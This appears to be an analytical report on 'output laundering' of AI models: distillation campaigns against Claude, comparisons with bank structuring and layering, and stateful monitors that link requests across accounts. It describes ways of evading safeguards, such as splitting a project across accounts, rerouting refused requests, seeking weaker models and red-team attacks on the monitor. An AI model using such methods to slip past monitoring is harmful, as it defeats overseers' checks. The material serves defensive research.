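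In its first disclosure, in February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of making over 16 million exchanges with Claude in total, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Rowe, *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude*, 2026). In June, it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had made nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026).

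Anthropic's September report gives much larger totals and attributes them to specific companies with what it calls high confidence. Each daily average below is the total divided by the length of its period, assuming for Alibaba and Moonshot that the activity lasted all three months.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | about 1.6 million |
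| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | about 20,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor guide to which company was most active. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high. The June and September figures for Alibaba cover overlapping months, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

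Not every exchange produces a new training example, either. Over ten days in June, Zhipu used most of its traffic to clean up material it had already collected, and Xiaomi had Claude judge the quality of some answers. But a count of a company's own traffic can miss material that it buys. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax ran a relay through a shell company, apparently to collect its customers' exchanges with American models.

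#### What carries over

Anthropic reports that the safeguards on Claude do not carry over to a model distilled from it. Part of the reason is that classifiers and account reviews are separate systems on the provider's side, so collecting Claude's answers does not copy them. Refusal training is part of the model, but a developer who collects mainly successful answers about programming gives the new model few refusals to learn from.

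Anthropic also says its research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. The suggested explanation is that general reasoning ability improves performance on almost everything. This would be a serious problem for per-model safeguards, because a filter that blocked every biology question would still let the useful reasoning through. But Anthropic gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

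A distilled model may still have some safeguards, since its developer can add them. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious cyber requests that CAISI gave it.

Zhipu's later model, GLM-5.3, may be the case where distillation matters most for misuse. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to extract cyber abilities from Claude Fable before releasing GLM-5.3. It gave up after Fable's safeguards made the results worse, then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, specifically because its staff thought their safeguards were weaker. Zhipu used Opus mainly to grade the other model's answers, so Anthropic saw only part of the campaign. It remains unclear how much of GLM-5.3's cyber ability came from the campaign and how much from Zhipu's own work.

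#### Claude's answers under another model's name

According to Anthropic, Moonshot also passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and displayed the answers as if its own model, Kimi, had written them. Over one ten-day period, it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 55 per account, which is not many for a programmer. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic says DeepSeek did something similar with selected customers who used its models through certain programming tools.

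A person who deliberately chose a model outside Anthropic's control may therefore have used Claude without knowing it. Claude could then have refused the request, but it would have come from an account with no connection to that person. Anthropic also saw projects it would normally never have seen. For example, one Moonshot customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance-camera records and asked whether a particular person was behaving abnormally.

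#### Responses to the accusations

The published replies predate the September report. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) in June. The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who said the allegations reflected anxiety about losing technological dominance and noted that distillation is common across the industry. Anthropic agrees that distillation is common, but the dispute is about fake accounts and permission, which Tian's point doesn't address.

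In July, the US government accused Moonshot of illegally using Anthropic's technology to build its flagship model. China rejected the claim and said its AI sector had progressed independently, The News International reported in *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

Google detected and blocked frequent attempts to copy its models' abilities in the last quarter of 2025, according to iAfrica's account of the company's February 2026 report. Google attributed the attempts to private companies and researchers and said it had not seen the most advanced hacking groups attack its models directly. This evidence from a second provider makes it more plausible that such campaigns are widespread, but it doesn't confirm the numbers or names in Anthropic's report.

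### How common these cases are

Nobody has published a rate for misuse across several models. Calculating one would require counting the harmful projects that used more than one model and all harmful projects, and no provider can get either count from its own records. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and novel, and it says they aren't typical misuse. Treating them as a representative sample would probably make spying seem too common and ordinary scams too rare.

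Selection also biases the published cases in the other direction, because a company can publish only what it detects. Anthropic found the research platform after a classifier blocked a request, and a political influence campaign in Kenya after a tip from OpenAI about repeat offenders on OpenAI's service. Someone who asks a strong model only for innocent work and never returns after a ban may give neither company a reason to investigate, and the theory of output laundering is mainly about such people.

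The Talos logs avoid some of this problem because they come from attackers' machines, but they have their own bias. As Biasini points out, they exist because attackers make mistakes. More careful attackers may switch models more or less often, and it isn't possible to tell which from the logs.

The companies also have an interest in the conclusions. Anthropic competes with the laboratories it accuses of distillation, and it uses its biology cases to argue for data retention and identity checks, some of which it had already introduced. Google's short notice of its November findings, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), also promotes its AI security product. These interests are no reason to assume the cases are false, and other investigators can check the technical details Anthropic published for many of them. Anthropic withheld the institutions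 and countries in the biology cases to protect scientists who may have done nothing wrong, so outsiders have to take much more about those cases on trust.

Anthropic came closest to a systematic count when it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 separate biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for misuse. The search covered only Anthropic's models and one kind of user, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 35 efforts also relied on another developer's model.

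## Structuring and layering, and how far the comparison with money laundering holds

The term "output laundering" compares this kind of misuse to money laundering, which banks have been trying to detect for decades. Banks face a similar difficulty, because each of a criminal's transactions can look ordinary on its own. But AI companies do not yet have the long public record that banks have of how well detection works and what it costs.

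### The three stages and the offence of structuring

Money laundering is anything that hides the link between a crime and the money it produced. McKenzie's *Money laundering and AML compliance* (AML stands for anti-money laundering) describes three stages. Suppose the fake charity also sends people out with collecting tins and takes in $40,000 in cash. Placement means getting the cash into the financial system, for instance by depositing it in a bank. Layering means moving it through a chain of transactions, perhaps between companies in several countries, to hide where it came from. Integration means ending up with money or property that looks legitimate, such as a flat rented to a real tenant. Launderers sometimes skip layering, and fewer schemes start with cash than in the past.

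At the placement stage, US law requires banks to report large cash transactions. When a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one business day, the bank must file a currency transaction report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. The bank must file whatever the reason for the transaction, and filing does not mean it suspects the customer of a crime.

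Structuring means breaking up cash transactions to avoid that report, the currency transaction report (CTR). FinCEN (2025) restated the definition in guidance issued jointly with the banking regulators. A person can act alone, with others or on behalf of others, and an attempt is enough. The transactions can be of any amount, on one day or several, at one institution or many. They count as structuring if the person makes them "for the purpose of evading CTR reporting requirements". The total doesn't have to exceed $10,000 at any one bank on any one day, and the money doesn't have to come from a crime.

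FinCEN's *Notice to Customers*, a leaflet for the public, gives the example of John, who sells his truck for $15,000 in cash. He knows that depositing it all at once would trigger a report, so he deposits $7,500 in the morning and returns later that day to deposit the other $7,500 with a different employee. Neither deposit exceeds the $10,000 reporting threshold, but the bank must add up the day's cash deposits and report the $15,000 to FinCEN. John's plan works only if the bank fails to connect the two visits, but he has committed structuring whether or not it does.

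If John had waited until the next day to make the second deposit, the bank would not have had to file a cash report, but he would still have been structuring. A neighbour who makes the same two deposits because a buyer paid in two instalments has done nothing wrong. The maximum penalty for John is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. Both double if the structuring involves more than $100,000 in a year or accompanies another crime.

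### How one bank looks for laundering

A bank that checked only for daily totals above $10,000 would miss most structuring. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005) says banks should also look for customers who spread deposits over several days. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual US examiners use to check banks' compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), describes some typical filters. One lists cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000. Another adds up smaller amounts over a longer period, so ten deposits of $3,000 in 15 days appear as $30,000. The bank groups transactions by name or tax number, which connects visits to different branches.

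More advanced systems compare a customer's activity with the account's own history or with that of similar customers. The manual warns against relying on history alone. A check-cashing business normally withdraws cash to pay its customers. If one has always deposited large amounts of cash instead, its latest deposit will match its history but still be unusual for that kind of business.

Structuring can also leave traces when it happens before the money reaches the bank. FFIEC's *Appendix G* mentions money orders with consecutive numbers and the same handwriting, each batch totalling less than the reporting threshold.

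#### Looking for layering

Layering is harder to find with filters on single accounts, because the suspicious feature may be the money's route. An $8,000 transfer is unremarkable by itself, but it looks suspicious if the same money passes through five accounts and returns to the first. Banks can represent accounts as points and transfers as lines between them, then use graph neural networks, which are machine-learning models that analyze each transfer together with the activity around it. A bank can follow the chain only as far as its own records go, unless it pools information with other banks.

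Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms*, tested such models, along with simpler ones, on artificial data covering about 5.1 million transactions between some 515,000 accounts. Only 5,177 of the transactions, about one in a thousand, were labelled suspicious. Adding the account's country and typical level of activity improved detection. However, the models that gained most from these details also tended to depend most on the country itself, in a way that differences in customers' behaviour didn't explain. Multerer and colleagues point out that an international student can easily have a new account, foreign status and transfers from abroad, all standard warning signs.

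A bank also has to decide how to combine evidence about one account. Suppose three of an account's hundred transactions score 0.9 for suspicion and the other 97 score 0.05. The average is below 0.08, so a system that relied on averages would probably ignore the account. *TRACK* (2026), a study of laundering detection in transaction networks, found that averaging can dilute sparse evidence. Methods that concentrated on the most informative transactions avoided this dilution, and their false alerts did not rise steadily as the researchers added ordinary activity. A strong model's provider has the same problem with an account that sends thousands of routine requests and three revealing ones.

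#### From alert to report

When a filter or model flags something, an analyst looks at the account's history, what the bank knows about the customer, and sometimes public sources. In FFIEC's example, a customer deposits $9,900 in cash on Monday and another $9,900 on Wednesday. Bank staff should look further but shouldn't assume that the customer is structuring.

If suspicion remains, the bank files a suspicious activity report. It must file one when the transactions total at least $5,000 and it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" money laundering or an attempt to avoid the reporting rules. It doesn't have to establish what crime, if any, the money is connected to. The bank has 30 days to file after detecting the suspicious facts, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. It must keep the report and supporting documents for five years and must not tell the customer. The law protects the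 bank from being sued over the report.

### False alarms

Most alerts do not lead to a report. Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 large and midsize American banks by their own lobby group, found that the banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or 4% of the number of alerts. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of those reports led to follow-up questions from law enforcement. Multiplying the two percentages gives about 16 follow-ups per 10,000 alerts, but this is only a rough guide because the first is a rate across all the banks and the second is a median.

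An analyst who closes an alert may have missed something, so a closed alert is not necessarily a false positive. Investigators can also use a report without contacting the bank. But even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when what it detects is rare. If one transaction in a thousand is suspicious, as in the artificial data, a system that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 800 suspicious transactions and 9,990 innocent ones in every million. About 93% of its alerts would be wrong.

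Better systems can reduce this burden. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of such technology, describes a model tested at the Norwegian bank DNB that cut manual reviews by 51% and detected 80% of suspicious cases. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move money. In a month of live use, it produced 302 alerts with a yield of 89%, or about 269 useful alerts, compared with 211 alerts and a yield of 61%, or about 129 useful alerts, for the older rules.

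The mule result is encouraging, but it comes from one month and a team of three analysts. Even the older rules did far better than the 4% in the bank survey, probably because they were designed to find likely bad actors rather than every unusual transaction. Yield also doesn't measure how many mules went unflagged.

### What the reports achieve

According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million cash reports that year. Of the investigations opened by the US tax authority's criminal division, only 11.7% began with a FinCEN filing, but 88.6% had at least one filing about the main subject. The reports therefore seem much more useful for adding to a case than for starting one. According to McKenzie, someone usually comes under suspicion for another reason, and investigators then search the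 filings for the name.

Adding up a customer's transactions may be worthwhile for this purpose. IRS (2026) reports that 66.8% of the agency's new criminal investigations had a main subject with a cash report, and 89.1% of those had at least one report that combined several transactions, or about 60% of all new investigations. This figure would be more informative alongside the share for innocent customers with similar businesses, because a restaurant owner who makes several deposits a day will also produce combined reports.

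GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), by the audit office that works for Congress, found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's portal to access only about 5.4% of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023. Court (2026), testifying to Congress for the Bank Policy Institute, which represents banks, argued that penalties for missed reports lead banks to file too many. Court also wants to abolish the requirement to add up a day's cash transactions, which would let John's plan succeed, at least in avoiding a cash report.

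#### How much laundering is stopped

Anti-money-laundering controls are usually judged by how much criminal money the authorities recover, and by that measure they do poorly. Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) estimates that the controls affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and cost over a hundred times what the authorities recover. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the underlying figures: the authorities intercept about $3 billion out of $3 trillion a year, and the controls cost businesses more than $300 billion.

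European estimates are higher but still low. For 2010 to 2014, Europol put seizures at 2.2% of criminal proceeds and final confiscations at 1.1%, according to the Irish Examiner's *Europol report shows €2.4bn out of €110bn criminal assets frozen*. A later official report, quoted by Agence Europe, put seizures at 2.2% to 4.4%. The range is wide because nobody knows how much criminals earn, and the report calls even its larger estimate of their income too low.

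Money recovered is an incomplete measure of success, because it leaves out cases where controls make a criminal give up a scheme or accept a slower and more expensive way of moving money. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, conclude that the American system is expensive and seems far from effective, though they acknowledge that its effectiveness is hard to measure. AI companies that copied it would probably catch a small share of misuse and learn little about the rest.

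### Where the comparison fits and where it breaks down

Splitting resembles structuring because both divide something that would trigger a safeguard into parts that don't. John's two deposits correspond to the separate requests for the fake charity's website, donation form and thank-you note. In both cases, the organisation that receives the parts can discover the whole by linking them. Passing the strong model's work through other models resembles layering because each step makes it harder to trace the final product to its source.

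The comparison works best inside one provider's own service. It works much less well after an answer leaves that service, partly because money laundering makes criminal money look clean, while output laundering makes a strong model's innocent work part of something harmful. A bank that questions a deposit may discover a crime that has already happened, but there may be no crime yet when the fraudster asks a strong model to build a customer portal for the fake investment firm.

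#### Money has to go somewhere, but information can be copied

If a launderer splits $15,000 into two deposits, they still add up to $15,000. If a mule's account receives $9,000 and sends out $8,800 the next day, the bank can see that the money is only passing through. Launderers who want to move ten times as much must make larger or more frequent transactions, which gives banks more to detect.

Unlike money, information can be copied. Once the fraudster has the portal, they can copy it for ten fake firms or sell it to other criminals without sending the strong model another request. The amount of activity the provider sees may therefore have little to do with the amount of harm, which makes detection harder. Even after detecting the misuse, the provider can close the fraudster's account but can't take back the portal. Banks, by contrast, can sometimes freeze stolen money before the thief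 withdraws it. Under one FinCEN programme, victims reported losses of over $362.6 million in fiscal 2025, and the programme's partners froze $182.2 million of that and returned $95.5 million.

#### Cash has a threshold

Because of the $10,000 rule, criminals know exactly what to avoid, but banks also know where to look. Deposits just below the line are worth checking, even if many turn out to be innocent. AI misuse is harder to detect because harm has no such threshold. Requests for help with a website, for example, don't become suspicious at any number. Glukhov and colleagues proposed a leakage limit that would set a threshold for some kinds of knowledge, but no provider can calculate it.

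Providers have their own limits, which are the points at which their classifiers and models refuse. A user who keeps rewording a refused request until it succeeds leaves a pattern a little like a series of $9,900 deposits. That pattern helps a provider find people who probe its safeguards, but not someone who asks only for the portal, because that request wouldn't be refused.

The lack of a public number gives AI companies a small advantage, because a misuser can't be sure how much borderline activity will lead to an account review, whereas John knows how much he can deposit. Fixed thresholds also go out of date. The cash threshold has been $10,000 since 1972, and GAO calculates that adjusting it for inflation would have raised it to about $72,880 by 2023 and eliminated at least 90% of the reports. The government recently lowered the threshold for reporting cash transactions to $1,000 for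 certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico, according to Blankenship (2026), in *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*. The Treasury may also raise the general thresholds and take account of how long a bank has known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

#### Banks must know their customers and report them

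A bank knows whether a customer who deposits $9,000 in cash every Monday owns a restaurant or studies at a university, and the deposits are more suspicious from a student. AI providers' identity checks vary, and a reseller relay can defeat them. Without reliable information about the customer, a provider has less basis for deciding what is unusual, so misuse is harder to detect.

The duty to report is another difference. FinCEN's guidance lists the businesses that must file suspicious activity reports, including banks, casinos, insurers and stockbrokers. AI providers are not on the list, so unless another law applies, a provider that discovers a suspicious project can decide for itself whether to tell anyone. It may also delete its records sooner. Banks keep suspicious activity reports for five years, while the retention periods described earlier are 30 days for Claude and 55 days for the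 Gemini API. Bank reports are most useful when a name comes up later for another reason, so short retention would remove much of the benefit of copying the banks' system.

A legal duty also imposes burdens that AI companies currently avoid. Banks spend an average of 21.41 hours on each suspicious activity report, according to a Bank Policy Institute survey described in Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. FinCEN estimated 1.98 hours. The gap is so large that the two figures may cover different work, and banks have an interest in a high figure. Reports can also harm customers. McKenzie says that many banks close an ordinary customer's account after a second report, although neither report proves that the customer did anything wrong.

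In one respect, AI misuse is easier to detect than money laundering. A bank sees an amount, a date, the parties and perhaps a short description, while an AI provider can see the whole request and answer unless a privacy agreement prevents it. It is as if John had to tell the bank clerk what he planned to do with the money, although he could still lie. For instance, the briefings that the Moscow procurement manager wrote with Claude's help stated the aim outright, which a bank's transaction records are unlikely to do.

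#### Transfers leave a record at both ends

When a customer sends $8,000 from one bank to another, the first bank records the money going out and the second records the same amount coming in, so an investigator can use the two records to follow the payment. US banks must keep records of transfers of $3,000 or more, and the Travel Rule requires them to pass on information about the sender with the payment. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* reports that in November 2026 FinCEN and the Federal Reserve withdrew a plan to lower the recordkeeping threshold to $250 for some cross-border transfers, and that FinCEN dropped its own plan to lower the Travel Rule threshold. Both thresholds remain at $3,000.

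When a user copies an answer from a strong model into a weak model on a laptop, the strong model's provider has a record of the answer, but not of the copying or where the answer went. This is more like handing over cash than making a bank transfer, and it makes layering through models much harder to trace than layering through banks.

If the second model belongs to another company that keeps records, both companies may hold the same passage of text, one as an output and the other as an input, and could in principle compare their records. But text is harder to match than a money transfer, because the amount transferred has to be the same at both ends, apart from fees, while someone can completely reword text without making it less useful. Two customers may also have the same text for innocent reasons, such as copying it from the same website.

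#### Banking has gatekeepers

A criminal who wants to spend a large sum openly usually has to deal with a regulated business. About 335,000 institutions and other filers send reports to FinCEN, which imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal 2025. The Treasury can also act against foreign businesses that it can't inspect. In October 2025, FinCEN cut the Cambodian Huione Group off from the US financial system.

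Nobody has comparable control over an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A regulator could penalise the developer or a website that distributes the model, but the existing copies would keep working. This difference probably hinders detection more than any other, because a misuser can do the most incriminating part of a project without going through a company. People who need more computing power than they have at home still have to rent it, and the server owner could act as a partial gatekeeper because it would know who paid, though not necessarily what the model wrote.

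Banks also vary in how strict they are. McKenzie describes how the trading firm Alameda Research found a regional Japanese bank with weak controls and moved tens of millions of dollars a day through it. Launderers look for the most permissive bank much as people misusing AI look for the most permissive model, with the difference that a regulator can put pressure on the bank.

### Could a law define misuse by its purpose?

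John's deposits are a crime because of why he made them. A legislature could similarly make it an offence to divide a project between AI requests or models in order to evade a safeguard. Prosecutors would not have to show that any single request was harmful, and they could act before the fake investment firm had taken anyone's money.

An offence copied directly from structuring would cover too many people. John avoids a report that the law requires, whereas a user who avoids a refusal is getting around a company's policy, which may differ from a competitor's and change with the next model. Strong models also refuse some legitimate questions, as SecureBio's test of Astra indicated. A biologist who takes one of those questions to a more permissive model intends to get around the refusal, so the offence would apply, just as structuring applies to a man who splits up his deposits to avoid the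 report, even if the cash came from honestly selling his truck.

A narrower offence could cover only people whose purpose is to cause harm or to help someone else cause it, which would exclude the biologist. But much of the conduct it covered would presumably already be illegal, for example as attempted fraud or conspiracy. The new offence would matter mainly in the early stages of a project, and perhaps for subjects such as dangerous pathogens, where waiting for an attempt is too risky.

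#### What a prosecutor would have to prove

To convict John, a prosecutor has to show that he split the money to avoid the report, so he must have known about the report. The amounts and timing of his deposits may suggest this, but an innocent customer's deposits can follow the same pattern. According to McKenzie, people who had never heard of structuring have faced serious legal consequences because their deposits looked like it.

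In a case against an AI user, a prosecutor would first have to link the requests to one another, then show that they belonged to one project and that the user divided it to avoid a safeguard rather than to save money or get a better result. The division by itself would prove almost nothing, because businesses routinely send different jobs to different models.

Fallback routing would be better evidence, because a refused request shows that the user knew about the refusal. Software that automatically sends refused requests elsewhere also shows planning. But the developers of the research platform that Anthropic investigated described their rerouting as a fix for excessive refusals, and an honest developer might say the same. A written statement of the aim, like the Moscow briefings, would be much stronger evidence, but many such statements would be on the user's own computer, where police could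 find them only if they already had grounds to search it.

Banks don't need proof of this kind to report a customer. They report when they have reason to suspect something and leave the rest to investigators. An AI provider can also restrict an account on suspicion, so a new offence wouldn't help it much with detection. The offence might deter some people who live where it applies, but probably not the users linked to Iranian security agencies or the procurement manager in Moscow, whose own governments are unlikely to prosecute them.

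## Monitoring that connects requests from different accounts

An AI provider can add up evidence of misuse from one account, but someone who spreads a project over five accounts leaves five short histories, each of which may look innocent. Even if no shared payment card or network address links the accounts, the provider can still compare the text of their requests, because requests that serve the same project may resemble each other.

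*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that looks for this resemblance. It runs while users wait for their answers, so it can refuse a request instead of only reporting it afterwards.

### How the monitor works

The monitor handles each request as follows:

1. An ordinary monitor, a language model that reads only the current conversation, gives the request a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
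2. An embedding model turns the conversation into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts about similar things get similar vectors.
3. The system compares the vector with the centre of each existing cluster, which is a group of similar conversations from any account. It adds the conversation to the nearest cluster or starts a new one.
4. The cluster keeps a list of its suspicious conversations, leaving out duplicates, and the system adds up the highest scores on the list.
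5. If the sum is high enough, or if the request is fairly suspicious by itself, a second language model reads the request together with the most suspicious conversations in the cluster. It then allows or refuses the request.

The similarity rule in the third step uses the inner product, which means multiplying the corresponding numbers in two vectors and adding up the results. For a new vector e and cluster centres c₁, c₂ and so on, the system finds the largest inner product:

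r = max ⟨e, cⱼ⟩

If r reaches a threshold τ, the conversation joins that cluster and the cluster's centre moves slightly towards the conversation's vector. Otherwise, the conversation starts a new cluster. Real vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If e is (0.6, 0.8), its inner product with a centre at (0.8, 0.6) is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and with a centre at (1, 0) it is 0.6. With τ at 0.9, the conversation joins the first cluster.

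The fourth step adds up only the k highest scores. It also requires k conversations above a minimum score, so one alarming conversation can't make a whole cluster look suspicious. Brown and colleagues set these thresholds on data separate from the test data.

The second language model has instructions to give more weight to evidence that recurs across sessions than to evidence repeated within one session. It should not refuse a request just for mentioning a software vulnerability, since defenders routinely discuss vulnerabilities.

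#### The cost of each request

Brown and colleagues give the cost of handling one request as:

O(1) + O(dM + M log M) + q × C

The O notation describes how the work grows. The first term is the ordinary monitor's work, which doesn't depend on how many other conversations the system has seen. In the second term, d is the length of each vector and M is the number of clusters, so dM is the work of comparing the request with every cluster's centre, and M log M is the work of sorting the results. C is the work of calling the second language model, and q is 1 if the system calls it and 0 if it doesn't.

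Clusters greatly reduce the computation needed to compare a new request with earlier conversations. Suppose each vector has 1,000 numbers and a million earlier conversations form 10,000 clusters. Comparing the request with every conversation would take a billion multiplications, while comparing it with the cluster centres would take 10 million. Regrouping all the conversations from scratch would take about a million billion, which is far too slow to do for every request.

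The ordinary monitor also takes a lot of computation, because a language model has to read every request. Monitoring the strong model's internal activity while it works takes less. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier trained to do this for a model made by the researchers' company, Reflection AI. When set to flag at most 5% of benign records, the classifier detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. With 64 users at once and one additional graphics processor, it slowed the model's output by 0.6%. Such a classifier could supply the suspicion scores for the first step, although this one was trained on examples of recognisable harm, which the pieces of a split project may not contain.

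### An example with invented scores

Suppose the investment fraudster from the earlier example uses five accounts to ask a strong model for parts of the fake firm. The ordinary monitor blocks requests that score above 0.8 and sends those scoring between 0.6 and 0.8 for a second review.

| Account | Request | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Account statements with balances that staff can edit | 0.35 |
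| B | A notice that withdrawals will be delayed | 0.45 |
| C | A welcome email that promises steady monthly returns | 0.40 |
| D | A login page for customers | 0.10 |
| E | A phone script for persuading customers to invest more | 0.40 |

No request comes near 0.6, so a monitor that judges them separately lets all five through. But all five concern a small investment firm, and the system puts them in the same cluster. Suppose the second language model reads a cluster only when its four highest scores add up to at least 1.5 and at least four conversations score 0.3 or more. After the first four requests, the sum is 0.35 + 0.45 + 0.40 + 0.10 = 1.30, and nothing happens. When account E asks for the phone script, that request's 0.40 replaces the login page's 0.10. The sum rises to 1.60, and the second language model reads the conversations together.

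Adding up only the highest scores also avoids the dilution that averaging can cause in bank monitoring. If 20 harmless conversations scoring 0.05 each join the cluster, the top four scores still add up to 1.60.

The second model might find that the statements and the withdrawal notice contain the same company name. Or it might find that four honest firms asked for similar things in the same week, which is why a high sum leads only to a closer look. If it refuses to write the phone script, the fraudster still has the answers to the first four requests.

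### How well it worked in tests

The test attack resembles output laundering. A weaker open-weight model, hidden from the monitor, divides cybersecurity exercises among a strong model's conversations in separate accounts. Brown and colleagues mixed these attacks at random into ordinary conversations with coding assistants and web-browsing agents, with 10 or 100 benign conversations for every harmful one. They tested 50 attacks and repeated the process five times with new benign traffic. For comparison, they ran the ordinary monitor by itself, with the same language model (GPT-4.1 mini) as the judge.

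An attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses any of its harmful requests. The false positive rate is the share of benign conversations in which the monitor refuses something.

| Benign traffic | Monitor | Attacks caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 times | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 times | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
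| 100 times | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 times | Ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The last two rows probably matter most to honest users. To catch 85% of the attacks, the ordinary monitor has to disrupt about twice as many benign conversations. In one stream with 27,200 benign conversations, it would disrupt about 2,450 instead of 1,170.

The stateful monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. With 100 times as much benign traffic, its time to detection was 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for the ordinary monitor. This measure counts a missed attack at its full length, so part of the improvement comes from missing fewer attacks rather than catching the same ones sooner. Twenty-five steps is still a lot of help, and could be most of the project for a user who is collecting finished work to use elsewhere.

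About 99% of requests took nearly the same time as they would have with the ordinary monitor. Most of the delay fell on the remaining 1%, which had to wait for the second language model.

#### Why the advantage narrows

Brown and colleagues report that the stateful monitor's advantage over the ordinary monitor narrows as benign traffic becomes very large. This is hard to see in the table because the rows have different false positive rates. The table does show that when the stateful monitor catches about 85% of attacks, it wrongly flags roughly 3% of benign conversations at 10 times the traffic and 4.3% at 100 times.

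They say that the method works when an attack leaves enough related evidence and honest conversations don't outnumber the harmful ones too heavily. The invented example suggests why. The fraudster's project produces four mildly suspicious conversations however busy the service is. If one in 500 honest conversations also lands in that cluster with a score of about 0.4, then 1,000 honest conversations add two such entries, and 10,000 add 20. In the second case, honest users alone push the sum past 1.5. The provider then has to raise the threshold, which lets the fraud through, or call the second model far more often and risk more wrong refusals. Clustering helps even less when honest users want exactly the same pieces and accounts can't be linked. Sun, Zhao and colleagues found that an adapted version of this monitor stopped no attacks in that situation (*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable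 Identities*, 2026).

Real services probably have far more than 100 benign conversations for every harmful one. At a false positive rate of 1.47%, a service with ten million benign conversations a day would wrongly interrupt 147,000 of them. The test rules were deliberately strict about cybersecurity, so a provider with looser rules might have a lower rate, but even a rate that looks small in an experiment can be far too high for a large service. It might be more practical to send suspicious clusters to investigators without interrupting the requests, though this would give up the chance to stop an attack in progress.

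#### Trying to defeat the monitor

Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor. They could see its suspicion scores and cluster assignments, and they made more than 100,000 attempts from 1,159 user IDs. The attacks showed that pieces of one attack could end up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, so the final version checks a set of related clusters. Ambiguous conversations also stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false alarms, so the final version removes duplicates and shows the second model only the most suspicious entries.

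The monitor also caught repeated jailbreaks, because people reuse variations of the same prompt even when they change accounts. It flagged more harmful requests as related activity built up across sessions, but not as a single conversation grew longer. This is evidence that information from other sessions helps, and that the stateful monitor's better results didn't come only from using a second model. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined enough attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

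The problem with neighbouring clusters comes partly from the embedding model. General-purpose embeddings group texts by subject, so a phone script and a page of account statements may be far apart even when they serve the same fraud. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains an embedding model to group requests by malicious purpose instead. Training moves the embeddings of each harmful project's pieces closer together and away from those of benign requests. TwinGate also uses a second, unmodified embedding model to recognise requests that nearly repeat an earlier one, and gives them the same decision.

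TwinGate uses no account information. It caught more than 76% of harmful projects that were not in its training data, with a false positive rate below 0.2%. In a related test, it first intervened at request 2.65 on average, after the user had received one or two answers. These figures look much better than Brown and colleagues' results, but the two systems faced different attacks. The same three language models also split up both the training and test projects for TwinGate, so a person who divides a project differently might be harder to catch.

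### Measuring uplift and detection together

Such monitors need to be tested on projects where the strong model makes a difference. Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, a 2025 collection of questions by Brown and colleagues, addresses this need. Its lead researcher also led the work on the stateful monitor.

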